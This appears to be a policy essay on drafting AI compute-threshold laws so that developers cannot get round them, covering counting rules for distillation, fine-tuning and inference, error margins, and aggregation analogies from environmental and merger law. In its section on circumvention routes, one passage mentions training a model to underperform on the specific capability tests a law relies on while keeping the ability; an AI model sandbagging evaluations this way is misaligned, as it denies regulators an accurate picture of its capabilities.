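# Anti-circumvention and anti-evasion drafting for AI capability and compute rules

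## Why numerical AI limits invite circumvention

A threshold rule imposes duties or prohibitions once a measured quantity passes a stated number. Income tax bands, speed limits and the size tests that excuse small companies from an audit all work this way. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have written threshold rules for artificial intelligence, mostly based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out while making a model. People try to get round threshold rules in most fields that have them, and the drafters of tax, banking, export and emissions law have developed legal tools in response. Whether those tools would work for AI depends first on what the number measures and how a developer could stay under it.

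The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the developer feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the training program keeps correcting the parameters. For the common design of language model, engineers use this approximation:

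training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out the correction to the parameters. A model with 150 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore uses 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10 percent below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 12 percent more text would put it over the threshold, though few users would notice a difference between the two versions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, training the smaller version in a week would take about 47,000 chips, and it would take more in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

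Compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because a developer can estimate it before training and because it correlates with what the finished model can do. The estimate is possible because the developer sets both factors in the formula when it plans the run. Researchers have also found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less evenly, with occasional jumps, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. The article adds that outsiders can check the compute figure, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and that a high threshold spares universities and small firms, because large runs are so expensive. A limit set by test score lacks most of these advantages. Nobody knows the score until the model exists,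 and evaluators have no agreed way to measure it.

California wrote the same preferences into SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the statutory definitions every year and to aim for ones that are simple, that a developer can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. This is sensible drafting, but a developer that can calculate a quantity in advance can also adjust it, and it learns where the limit is before committing any money.

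### The thresholds in current law

| Law | Threshold | Effect of passing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "high impact capabilities", which put the model in the systemic-risk class | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The model is a "frontier model", and its developer owes transparency and incident reports | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force |
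| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | As in California, with some stricter terms | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The European number is unchanged in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended to 27 July 2026. The European dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a guide to those amendments. Before New York's law took effect, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the first version and added definitions that follow California's almost word for word. The effective date comes from the codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both states add a second threshold, under which the heavier duties fall only on a frontier developer whose revenue, combined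 with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American compute threshold. It called for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State law still uses the 10^26 threshold, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

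Fixed thresholds become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although Article 51 provides for such amendments. As a threshold ages, different firms have a reason to game it. The leading developers passed the EU threshold years ago and could hardly go back below it and keep their lead. The firms with the most to gain from staying just below it are probably those slightly behind the leaders.

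### How much room a compute limit leaves

Heim and Koessler list resistance to circumvention as an advantage of compute thresholds. They argue that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, using less compute produces a less capable model, which poses less of the risk that the law addresses. They accept that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they consider this ordinary progress rather than circumvention.

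The argument is sound if its condition holds, but that condition is hard to meet because developers change their algorithms all the time. They also improve models after the main training run, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that such improvements can equal a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute. Even at the low end of that range, a model trained with half the threshold compute could perform like one trained with two and a half times the threshold. All three laws in the table therefore count compute beyond the main run, though a developer can still improve a model after the counting stops.

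Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds an economic objection. American banking law regulates banks partly by size, but banks generally want to grow, which counteracts the incentive to stay small. Compute is a cost that developers want to reduce whatever the law provides, so a threshold strengthens an incentive they already have. The essay concludes that legislators should stop using compute to trigger the regulation of models. That goes too far if the threshold serves only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler would use it, with closer examination of the models above it deciding what the developer must do. But a filter has to catch the right models, and the essay is right that developers will keep finding ways to do more with less compute.

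### Planning, avoidance and evasion

Many developers under a numerical limit have done nothing that a law should stop. A start-up may train a small model because its customers need nothing larger, and California's legislature recorded its wish to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. Avoidance, by contrast, means arranging one's affairs to stay within a rule's words while defeating its purpose. For example, a developer that would have trained a large model in one run might instead reach the same model through steps that are not added together under the rule's wording. Evasion means breaking the rule and concealing the breach, as when a developer passes 10^26 operations and reports a lower figure. The term "circumvention" covers both avoidance and evasion.

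Evasion and avoidance call for different tools. A regulator needs inspection and penalties to counter evasion. Inspection alone does little against avoidance, because a complete and honest record would show no breach, so the regulator needs a better-drafted rule or a power to look past the rule's wording. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of thresholds, calls it hard to imagine that a company would spend hundreds of millions on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being discovered. That is a fair point about evasion, but it doesn't address avoidance, which a company can practise openly on its lawyers' advice.

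The border between avoidance and evasion is often unclear, and some scholars call conduct along it "avoision". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the idea to the EU AI Act. It covers only manoeuvres that comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and leave the firm better off than compliance would. On the last point, it cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs, against fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. High compliance costs give a firm a reason to escape the rule, while the risk of a heavy fine encourages it to do so without breaking the letter of the law. These figures fit ordinary AI products better than frontier models. The top fine applies to the Act's prohibited practices, and €400,000 is small beside the cost of developing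 GPT-4, which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, put at much more than $100 million. A frontier developer would more likely want to escape delay, disclosure or the duty to test.

Yew and colleagues sort the manoeuvres by what the firm is trying to escape. A firm may try to leave the law's scope altogether, for instance by keeping a system at a distance from the EU market. It may stay in scope and claim an exemption, such as the one for models that serve only scientific research. Or it may accept that the law applies and aim for a lighter category within it. As an example of leaving the law's scope, they cite seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. The rule covered a technique rather than its result, and a compute threshold has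 the same weakness because it covers an input when the legislature is concerned with the output. Breeders had, however, been irradiating seed for decades before the EU had any such rules, so a producer who did it afterwards may not have been trying to escape them.

Compute thresholds can have different legal effects. In the EU, a model just under 10^25 FLOP falls into a different category, but its provider must still prepare technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. In California, a model under 10^26 operations falls outside the definition of a frontier model, so the duties tied to that definition do not apply. Developers therefore have more to gain from staying below the threshold in California, although it is ten times as high.

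There is little evidence of actual gaming. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote, and they rely on precedents from other fields. Drafters are therefore preparing for conduct that is plausible and easy to attempt but whose frequency is unknown.

### The routes to foresee

The simplest way to get around a numerical limit is to divide one project among several training runs, accounts or contractors, each below the threshold. Lawyers call this structuring when it is done to escape a duty, and some scholars have proposed that regulators monitor compute use below the threshold to catch it.

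A developer can also build on earlier models, so that much of the computation behind the new model has already been done, by the developer or someone else. One way is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. Another is merging existing models. Hyperdimensional describes how researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI combined open models into one that beat its components on benchmarks, with very little new compute.

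Developers can also shift computation from training to inference, when the trained model runs. They can use more inference compute by having the model reason at greater length or produce several answers and keep the best. A system with less training compute can then match one with more. Transformer's essay noted this shift in 2024 and suggested that laws could count inference compute too.

Activity can also move between companies or countries. An affiliate or partner may do part of the work, and because engineers use data centres remotely, a compute provider can set up where rules are lighter while its customers stay where they are.

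A developer can get around a limit based on test scores by training a model to do badly on the specific tests the law relies on while keeping the ability they are meant to detect. An evaluator can also steer the result through the choice of method.

Developers do most of these things for ordinary reasons too. They distil models to make them cheaper to run and rent data centres abroad because power is available there. Even a suspiciously low score on a capability test is innocent if the developer has removed dangerous knowledge from the model, which is what the law is meant to achieve.

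### Five questions for a borrowed tool

A legal tool that works on taxpayers or banks may rely on facts about tax or banking that have no equivalent in AI. These questions help judge whether the tool would also work for AI.

1. Is the rule's purpose clear enough to test conduct against? Without a purpose there is nothing for avoidance to defeat. The EU is fairly well placed: Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer that reaches such capabilities with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is within that purpose whatever its total. California is harder. Its legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation might then be necessary. A developer below the line could reply that the legislature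 saw the gap and left it open.

2. Is there a normal course of conduct to compare with? A tax inspector can set a strange sale beside the way people usually sell such things. AI training has no such settled pattern. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and researchers have estimated that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. A training plan that looks contrived one year may be routine the next.

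3. Can an enforcer prove purpose? Compute costs money, so almost any step that reduces it has a commercial explanation. A tool that turns on motive will need evidence from inside the company, such as a planning document that gives the threshold as the reason for a design.

4. Does the remedy come in time? A tax authority that wins its case after six years can still collect the tax, with interest. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, no court can call them back. Tools that correct matters afterwards therefore suit reporting duties better than limits meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

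5. What do mistakes cost honest developers? Part of a threshold's value is that a company can tell early whether the law covers it, and every broad anti-avoidance power gives up some of that certainty. The loss falls hardest on small firms, which can least afford legal advice or extra testing. It also depends on the duty at stake. A developer wrongly required to publish a transparency report loses some staff time, while one wrongly stopped from training may lose its place in the market, so a drafter can accept a wider and less certain tool in the first case than in the second.

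## Deciding which computation counts

A compute threshold has two parts, a number and a rule for what goes into the total. Public debate focuses on the number, but the counting rule determines whether a developer gains anything by merging models or training on another model's outputs. If the law counts the computation used to produce both of the merged models, merging them does not lower the total. Applying a counting rule also requires no proof of motive, since the developer only has to add up operations and compare the total with the threshold.

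### The European Commission's counting rules

The EU AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the main run), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset). An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turns the recital into rules for counting compute. A provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market) should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission thought a complete list impossible because methods vary so much and change so fast, so it gave examples of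 compute that counts and compute that doesn't.

In the table, synthetic data means training material that a model has written, and weights are the model's parameters.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's parameters | Yes | Covers fine-tuning as well as the main run |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes | Discarded samples count too: if a developer generates 100 and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100 |
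| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes | Covers merging, averaging and using old weights as a starting point |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No | The Commission's reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | The exclusion applies even if the parent and the new model are the same model |
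| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | A reward model scores the main model's answers during training |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | These diagnose the model without improving it |
| Experiments that yield only lessons for human researchers | No | Covers failed attempts at synthetic data whose results the developer throws away |
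| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | A common engineering shortcut that adds operations but no capability |

Most of the exclusions are sensible. Counting safety tests would discourage testing, and nobody could say which failed experiments belong to which model. But two exclusions may cause trouble later. The Commission set no size limit on excluded reward models, although the scores from a large one can pass on a good deal of what it has learnt. The exclusion for experiments covers lessons "learnt by humans", so it is unclear whether it applies when an AI system runs the experiments and applies the lessons itself.

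The largest difference in treatment is between reusing a model's weights and training on its outputs. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold, although merging takes hardly any computation. If the developer instead trains a new model on the two models' outputs, none of the computation used to train those two models counts.

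The Commission also uses "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it means the cumulative total just described, but for the lower 10^23 FLOP threshold, which helps identify general-purpose models, it means only the compute that directly updates parameters. It would be better for a statute to use a separate term for each sense.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it warns that the list of exclusions may change. A developer that relies on an exclusion therefore takes some risk that the Commission will withdraw it or that the Court will read the recital more broadly.

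The European Commission's official download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the text 18 July 2025 and shows no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. These later dates are probably mistakes, because the update describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion as the 2025 text.

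### A worked example of distillation

Suppose a developer owns a teacher model with 10^12 parameters and has it write 5 × 10^12 tokens of training text. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, with no correction to work out. The writing therefore takes:

2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP

The developer then trains a student model with 3 × 10^10 parameters on that text:

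6 × 3 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

Under the Commission's rules, the student's total is 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Almost all of it comes from generating text with the teacher model. The compute used to train the teacher isn't counted, even though training a model of that size on 10^13 tokens would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

If the developer puts the 5 × 10^12 tokens on a public website, the first term disappears and the total falls to 9 × 10^23, or 9 percent of the threshold, even though the student model is exactly the same. Publishing also gives the data to competitors, which is a drawback for the developer. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission may still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can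 do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but either way someone must first notice the model.

A narrower exclusion would close most of this gap. The Commission had a good reason to leave out data collected from the web, because a developer cannot tell which pages a model wrote or how much computation that took. That reason does not apply to data the developer generated itself, for which it has records. A statute could count computation that the developer or an affiliate used to generate training data, even if the data has been published. The exclusion would then apply only to data generated by unaffiliated parties.

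The compute used to train the teacher is harder to deal with. If a law counted all of it, every small student of a large model would cross the threshold, even one that only sorts customer emails. A developer that pays for access to another company's model also rarely knows how much compute was used to train that model.

### Margins of error and numerical precision

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating the total. A provider can use the parameters-and-tokens formula, where it suits the design of the model, or it can work from its hardware:

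compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the training run achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each with an assumed peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At 50 percent utilisation, the run used about 10^23 FLOP. At 40 percent the estimate would be a fifth lower, so a developer near a threshold has a reason to prefer a low utilisation figure. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla examined both methods in a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, part of its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They say that compute is difficult to estimate for complex model designs and that standard methods are needed.

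The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.29 × 10^25 and still have given an acceptable estimate. Actual compute could exceed the 10^25 threshold in this way for any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24. The Commission requires the provider's best judgement and a record of its assumptions and of the uncertainty, so a provider may not just pick the lowest defensible number, though an enforcer would find it hard to prove that it had.

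The Commission justifies the margin mainly by the difficulty of estimating computation before training ends. After training, the developer knows how many chips it used and for how long. A drafter could therefore allow 30 percent for the forecast and much less for the final figure. The law could also compare the top of the estimated range with the threshold, so that a developer reporting 9.9 × 10^24 plus or minus 30 percent would be over the threshold unless it measured more precisely. This would catch some models that are below the threshold. That is tolerable in the EU, because a provider over the threshold can still try to persuade the Commission that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. In California, a model above the threshold is a frontier model whatever its capabilities, so a false positive is more serious.

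The Commission's rule counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips can store a number in a longer or shorter format, such as 16 bits or 8. Shorter formats are less exact but faster, and developers increasingly train with them. Equal counting removes the incentive a developer would otherwise have to lower its total by switching to a shorter format while training much the same model. It is still unclear whether whole-number (integer) operations count, because the EU threshold is in floating-point operations only. California's wording, "integer or floating-point operations", is safer because it covers both.

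### Fine-tuning and distillation in American law

California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25 therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.02 × 10^26. The definition does not mention distillation or synthetic data, so on its natural reading, the student model in the worked example would count as using 9 × 10^23 operations in California, whether or not the developer published the data.

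The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of those if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended law appears to have dropped the distillation clause, because it follows California's definitions, which have no such clause.

The clause is worth reviving in a modified form. Requiring the teacher to be over the threshold limits the clause to students of the most powerful models, and the cost floor exempts the email sorter. But a floor in dollars exempts larger models as computing gets cheaper, and it needs its own rule for which costs count. At a rough price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, training the student in the worked example would cost about $900,000, well below the floor, while generating its data would cost another $10 million.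 A drafter could instead set the floor in operations and count those used to generate the data. The clause should apply only if the developer knew, or had reason to know, that the teacher was over the threshold.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes this as a gap, because fine-tuning apparently would not have counted if the starting model was below 10^26 operations. If so, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25 without the bill covering the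 result.

A court might have disagreed with them. The bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model or a derivative of one. Further training of a smaller model was therefore arguably ordinary training, and its compute would have counted towards the main threshold. SB 53 avoids the argument by adding together the compute from all stages.

SB 1047 also had a category for derivatives, which included copies of a covered model with changes other than fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest this category could have included distilled models. That seems doubtful, because a student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's outputs is not a copy of the teacher.

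### Correcting the count for cheaper methods

Pistillo and Villalobos want the law not only to add up the stages but also to adjust its count or its threshold when a developer uses a technique that gives more capability for the same training compute. They wrote for the AI Act and President Biden's executive order, but state law now also uses the 10^26 figure in their calculations.

#### The 15 percent rule for fine-tuning

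Their first proposal is to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one go or in instalments. They derive the figure from a published scaling law known as Chinchilla, under which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They estimate that error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2 percent before one can be 95 percent confident that it is real. To reduce error by 2 percent, compute has to rise by a factor of

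0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

which is an increase of 14.4 percent, and they round it up to 15.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is the smallest improvement in average error that a researcher could detect. The paper treats it as the point at which new general capabilities appear, which does not follow. The paper itself cites a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

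The 15 percent rule also creates a second threshold for developers to stay under. In the example above, fine-tuning adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations to a model of 9 × 10^25, an increase of 13.3 percent, so it would not count. The model would legally remain at 9 × 10^25 although the developer had used more than 10^26. A developer that started just below 10^26 could reach nearly 1.15 × 10^26 this way.

Their example of the rule does not work. They write that, with a 15 percent allowance, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. Adding 15 percent gives only about 1.7 × 10^25, and such a model would need fine-tuning worth more than five times its original training to reach the threshold. For 15 percent of fine-tuning to be enough, a model must start at about 8.7 × 10^25. They may have been thinking of 1.5 × 10^25 as 15 percent of the threshold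 itself.

A practical reason for an allowance was that no regulator could follow every model developers share. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Outsiders who modify someone else's large model need an allowance, but the original developer doesn't, because it has its own compute records. The Commission gives outsiders a separate allowance by treating a modifier as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

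#### Tenfold for reuse, 20 to 76 percent for expansion

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two options for regulating distillation and two related techniques. The law could cover a new model whenever its teacher model is over the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or it could lower the threshold about tenfold for models made this way, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

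The factor of ten comes from a mixed set of results. Orca, a small language model trained on explanations written by OpenAI's models, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but DistilBERT was only 40 percent smaller. In reinforcement learning, students with expert teachers matched models trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Reusing earlier work saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the old model, and two to five when the aim was to beat it.

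A factor of ten is therefore near the top of the range, and some of these figures compare model sizes rather than abilities. In Pistillo and Villalobos's plot of distilled language models against others of equal performance, the best distilled models save 60 percent of the compute, a factor of 2.5. Dividing the threshold by ten would cover many students weaker than the models the law targets. It would also fail to cover the student in the worked example once the developer had published the data, because 9 × 10^23 is below the reduced threshold of 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos's first option, which is based on the teacher, would cover that student.

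Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and training the larger model from there, which lets it learn faster than a model trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collect studies that report compute savings of roughly 20 to 76 percent. For expanded models, they propose lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 on the most cautious assumption. The 76 percent figure comes from an image-recognition model. The best result they cite for a GPT-type text model is about 60 percent, and all the models studied were tiny by current standards.

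Part of the problem has gone away in the EU because the Commission now counts the training behind inherited weights. The rest comes from efficient engineering, which saves compute in many other ways too, such as through better data. If a statute lowers its threshold for two named techniques, developers have a reason to prefer a third. A regulator would also have to measure how much compute each technique saves at the scale of current models, and keep measuring it. For most of these methods, a drafter would do better to count every stage of training fully, then lower the threshold for everyone if it has become too high.

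### Inference compute

When a developer uses extra computation at inference instead of in training, the system solves harder problems but its cumulative training compute stays the same. Adding up training compute more carefully does not help in this case.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request than is usual for a model's size can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, the gains usually level off. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. This is probably because programs can often check answers in those fields, so a system can generate many attempts and pick out a correct one.

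One proposal is to convert the excess inference compute into training compute and add it to the total. In the example given, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per request, and the developer raises this to 10^15. The example gives this as an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four; three would give 10^14. The error does not change the conclusion, because at the proposed conversion rate either increase is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. That puts the model at the equivalent of 10^26 operations, well over the EU threshold.

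The example also shows that the proposal would cover many more models. A model trained with 10^24 operations is a factor of ten below the EU line. If the exchange rate between inference and training compute holds for smaller increases, ten to thirty times the usual inference would take the model across that line, and a model that reasons at length before answering can easily use that much. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that hundreds of models above 10^23 operations would need monitoring and that the rate varies by task. They add that heavy inference may be too expensive to attract developers trying to avoid the law. But expense is a weak safeguard against a dangerous capability, because someone who needs only one answer can afford to pay a lot for it.

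A more basic objection to including inference compute in the total is that it depends on who is using the model and for what, whereas training compute is fixed when training ends. If the developer has released the weights, users decide how much inference compute to use, and the developer cannot know the figure. Counting all inference across all users would be worse still, because the total would rise with the model's popularity even if its capabilities stayed the same.

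Some inference should still count. When a model generates its own training data, or makes many attempts at a problem so that the training program can reward the good ones, engineers call the computation inference, but it improves the model's parameters. The EU rules count the generation of non-public training data for this reason, and the general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities should cover the attempts as well. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but leaves open whether the compute for the attempts counts. A drafter can settle this by counting all computation that produces training material, even if engineers classify it as inference.

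A law could address inference after release without a conversion formula in several ways. It could require developers to report the highest inference setting that they offer or have tested, alongside the training total, and let the regulator use both in deciding which models to examine. It could specify how much inference compute evaluators must use when they test a model, so that a developer cannot show a model's abilities only at its lowest inference setting. Or it could rely on designation for models that are below the training threshold but perform like those above it. Heim and Koessler similarly want regulators to complement compute thresholds with other measures rather than rely on compute alone. Reporting the highest setting is the easiest of the three to add to an existing statute, and it places very little burden on an honest developer.

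### Keeping the number up to date

Even with a perfect count of compute, a threshold goes out of date, and drafters have to decide whether to lower or raise it. Algorithms improve, so a given capability takes less compute each year, which suggests lowering the threshold. But the leading developers also use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold catches a growing number of models that are no longer near the front, which suggests raising it. Rates from the period up to 2024 show how far apart the two resulting thresholds could be. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes about 6 × 10^23 three years later. If the compute behind leading models starts at 10^25 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, it reaches 6.4 × 10^26 over the same period. A threshold that tracks the leading models would then be about a thousand times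 higher than one that tracks the capability.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. If the legislature is worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold should fall, since the danger does not shrink when other models become more powerful. If the legislature wants to supervise whichever models are the most advanced, the threshold should rise. The AI Act points to the second purpose. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". But the article also lists "algorithmic improvements" as an example of a reason to amend, and these are a reason to lower the thresholds if the concern is a fixed level of capability.

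The Commission has a duty to amend but has not yet done so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) relayed a report by the news service MLex on an internal Commission note. According to its headline, the year's priorities included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update. The duty to amend "when necessary" has no deadline, so it is hard to show that the Commission is late.

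Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology conducts an annual review but can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold itself from 2027. An earlier draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote in a footnote, needed no agency to update the threshold. It covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. That wording would still cover models that reach this performance with less compute, whether through better algorithms or distillation. However, it gives up much of the certainty that makes compute attractive as a measure, and the benchmarks of 2024 are now so easy that they no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

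A fixed threshold with a firm timetable for reviewing it is probably a better compromise. The statute could state the threshold's purpose and require the regulator to publish a decision with reasons every year, even if it decides to change nothing. The statute could also set a notice period for changes, so that a developer already training a model knows which threshold applies. If the regulator misses its deadline, the threshold could move by a percentage set in the statute until the regulator acts.

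## Adding up separate runs, companies and accounts

A counting rule decides which operations go into a model's total, but it does little good if a developer can divide the work among several runs or companies and present each share as a total of its own. An aggregation rule adds separate acts together before anyone compares them with the threshold. Its drafter has to choose which acts to join, whose acts, over what period, and who must do the sum. The acts, the persons and the period can go into a formula:

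S = Σ C(r, p, t), for every run r in R, person p in P and time t in T

The duty applies if the total compute that related persons use on related runs within the time window exceeds the limit. A developer who wants to stay under the limit without using less compute will try to move part of the work outside the related runs, the related persons or the time window, for instance into a company that does not count as connected. The rule also fails if nobody with a duty to add up the compute has all the figures.

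Lawmakers in other fields have made these choices in very different ways.

| Rule | What it adds together | Whose | Period | Who does the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clean-air permits, sources | Emissions of units in one industrial grouping on neighbouring land | One person, or persons under common control | Potential emissions in a year | The operator |
| US clean-air permits, projects | Emission increases from "substantially related" changes to a plant | The plant's operator | Presumption against joining changes three or more years apart | The operator |
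| US Treasury's 50 Percent Rule | Ownership stakes in one company | All sanctioned owners, related or not | The moment of dealing | Anyone who deals with the company |
| US merger notification | Shares already held, and assets bought from the same seller | The buyer's ultimate parent and all it controls | 180 days for assets | The merging parties |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Users of one platform service | The whole corporate group | Three financial years | The company, which must notify the Commission |

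### Lessons from air pollution, sanctions and mergers

A US plant that can emit more than a set amount of a pollutant each year, often 100 tons, is a "major source" and needs a stricter permit. Its owner therefore gains by treating each boiler or well as a separate plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts units as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are on "contiguous or adjacent properties" and are under common control.

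The EPA lost *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012) over the meaning of "adjacent". It had treated a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over some 43 square miles, as a single source because the wells fed the plant. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year. A federal appeals court rejected the decision by two votes to one, holding that "adjacent" means physically near and doesn't cover distant units that merely work together. The EPA tried to confine the ruling to the states under that court, but in 2014 another appeals court held that this broke the agency's own regulations on uniform treatment. An AI statute meant to join runs because one builds on another should therefore say so explicitly, since a court might not infer it.

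The EPA has also had trouble defining control. In 2018 it settled on a narrow test, the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules. Under that test, depending on one large customer does not by itself put a supplier under that customer's control.

A separate policy deals with owners who divide one expansion into several small ones. An increase of 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year can trigger a full review, so two changes of 30 tons each could avoid it unless they are counted together. The EPA counts changes together if they are "substantially related", meaning they depend on each other technically or economically. It issued this test in 2009, suspended it almost at once and brought it into effect only in 2018. The test is flexible enough to cover new kinds of project, but a company planning an expansion can't be sure how a regulator will apply it.

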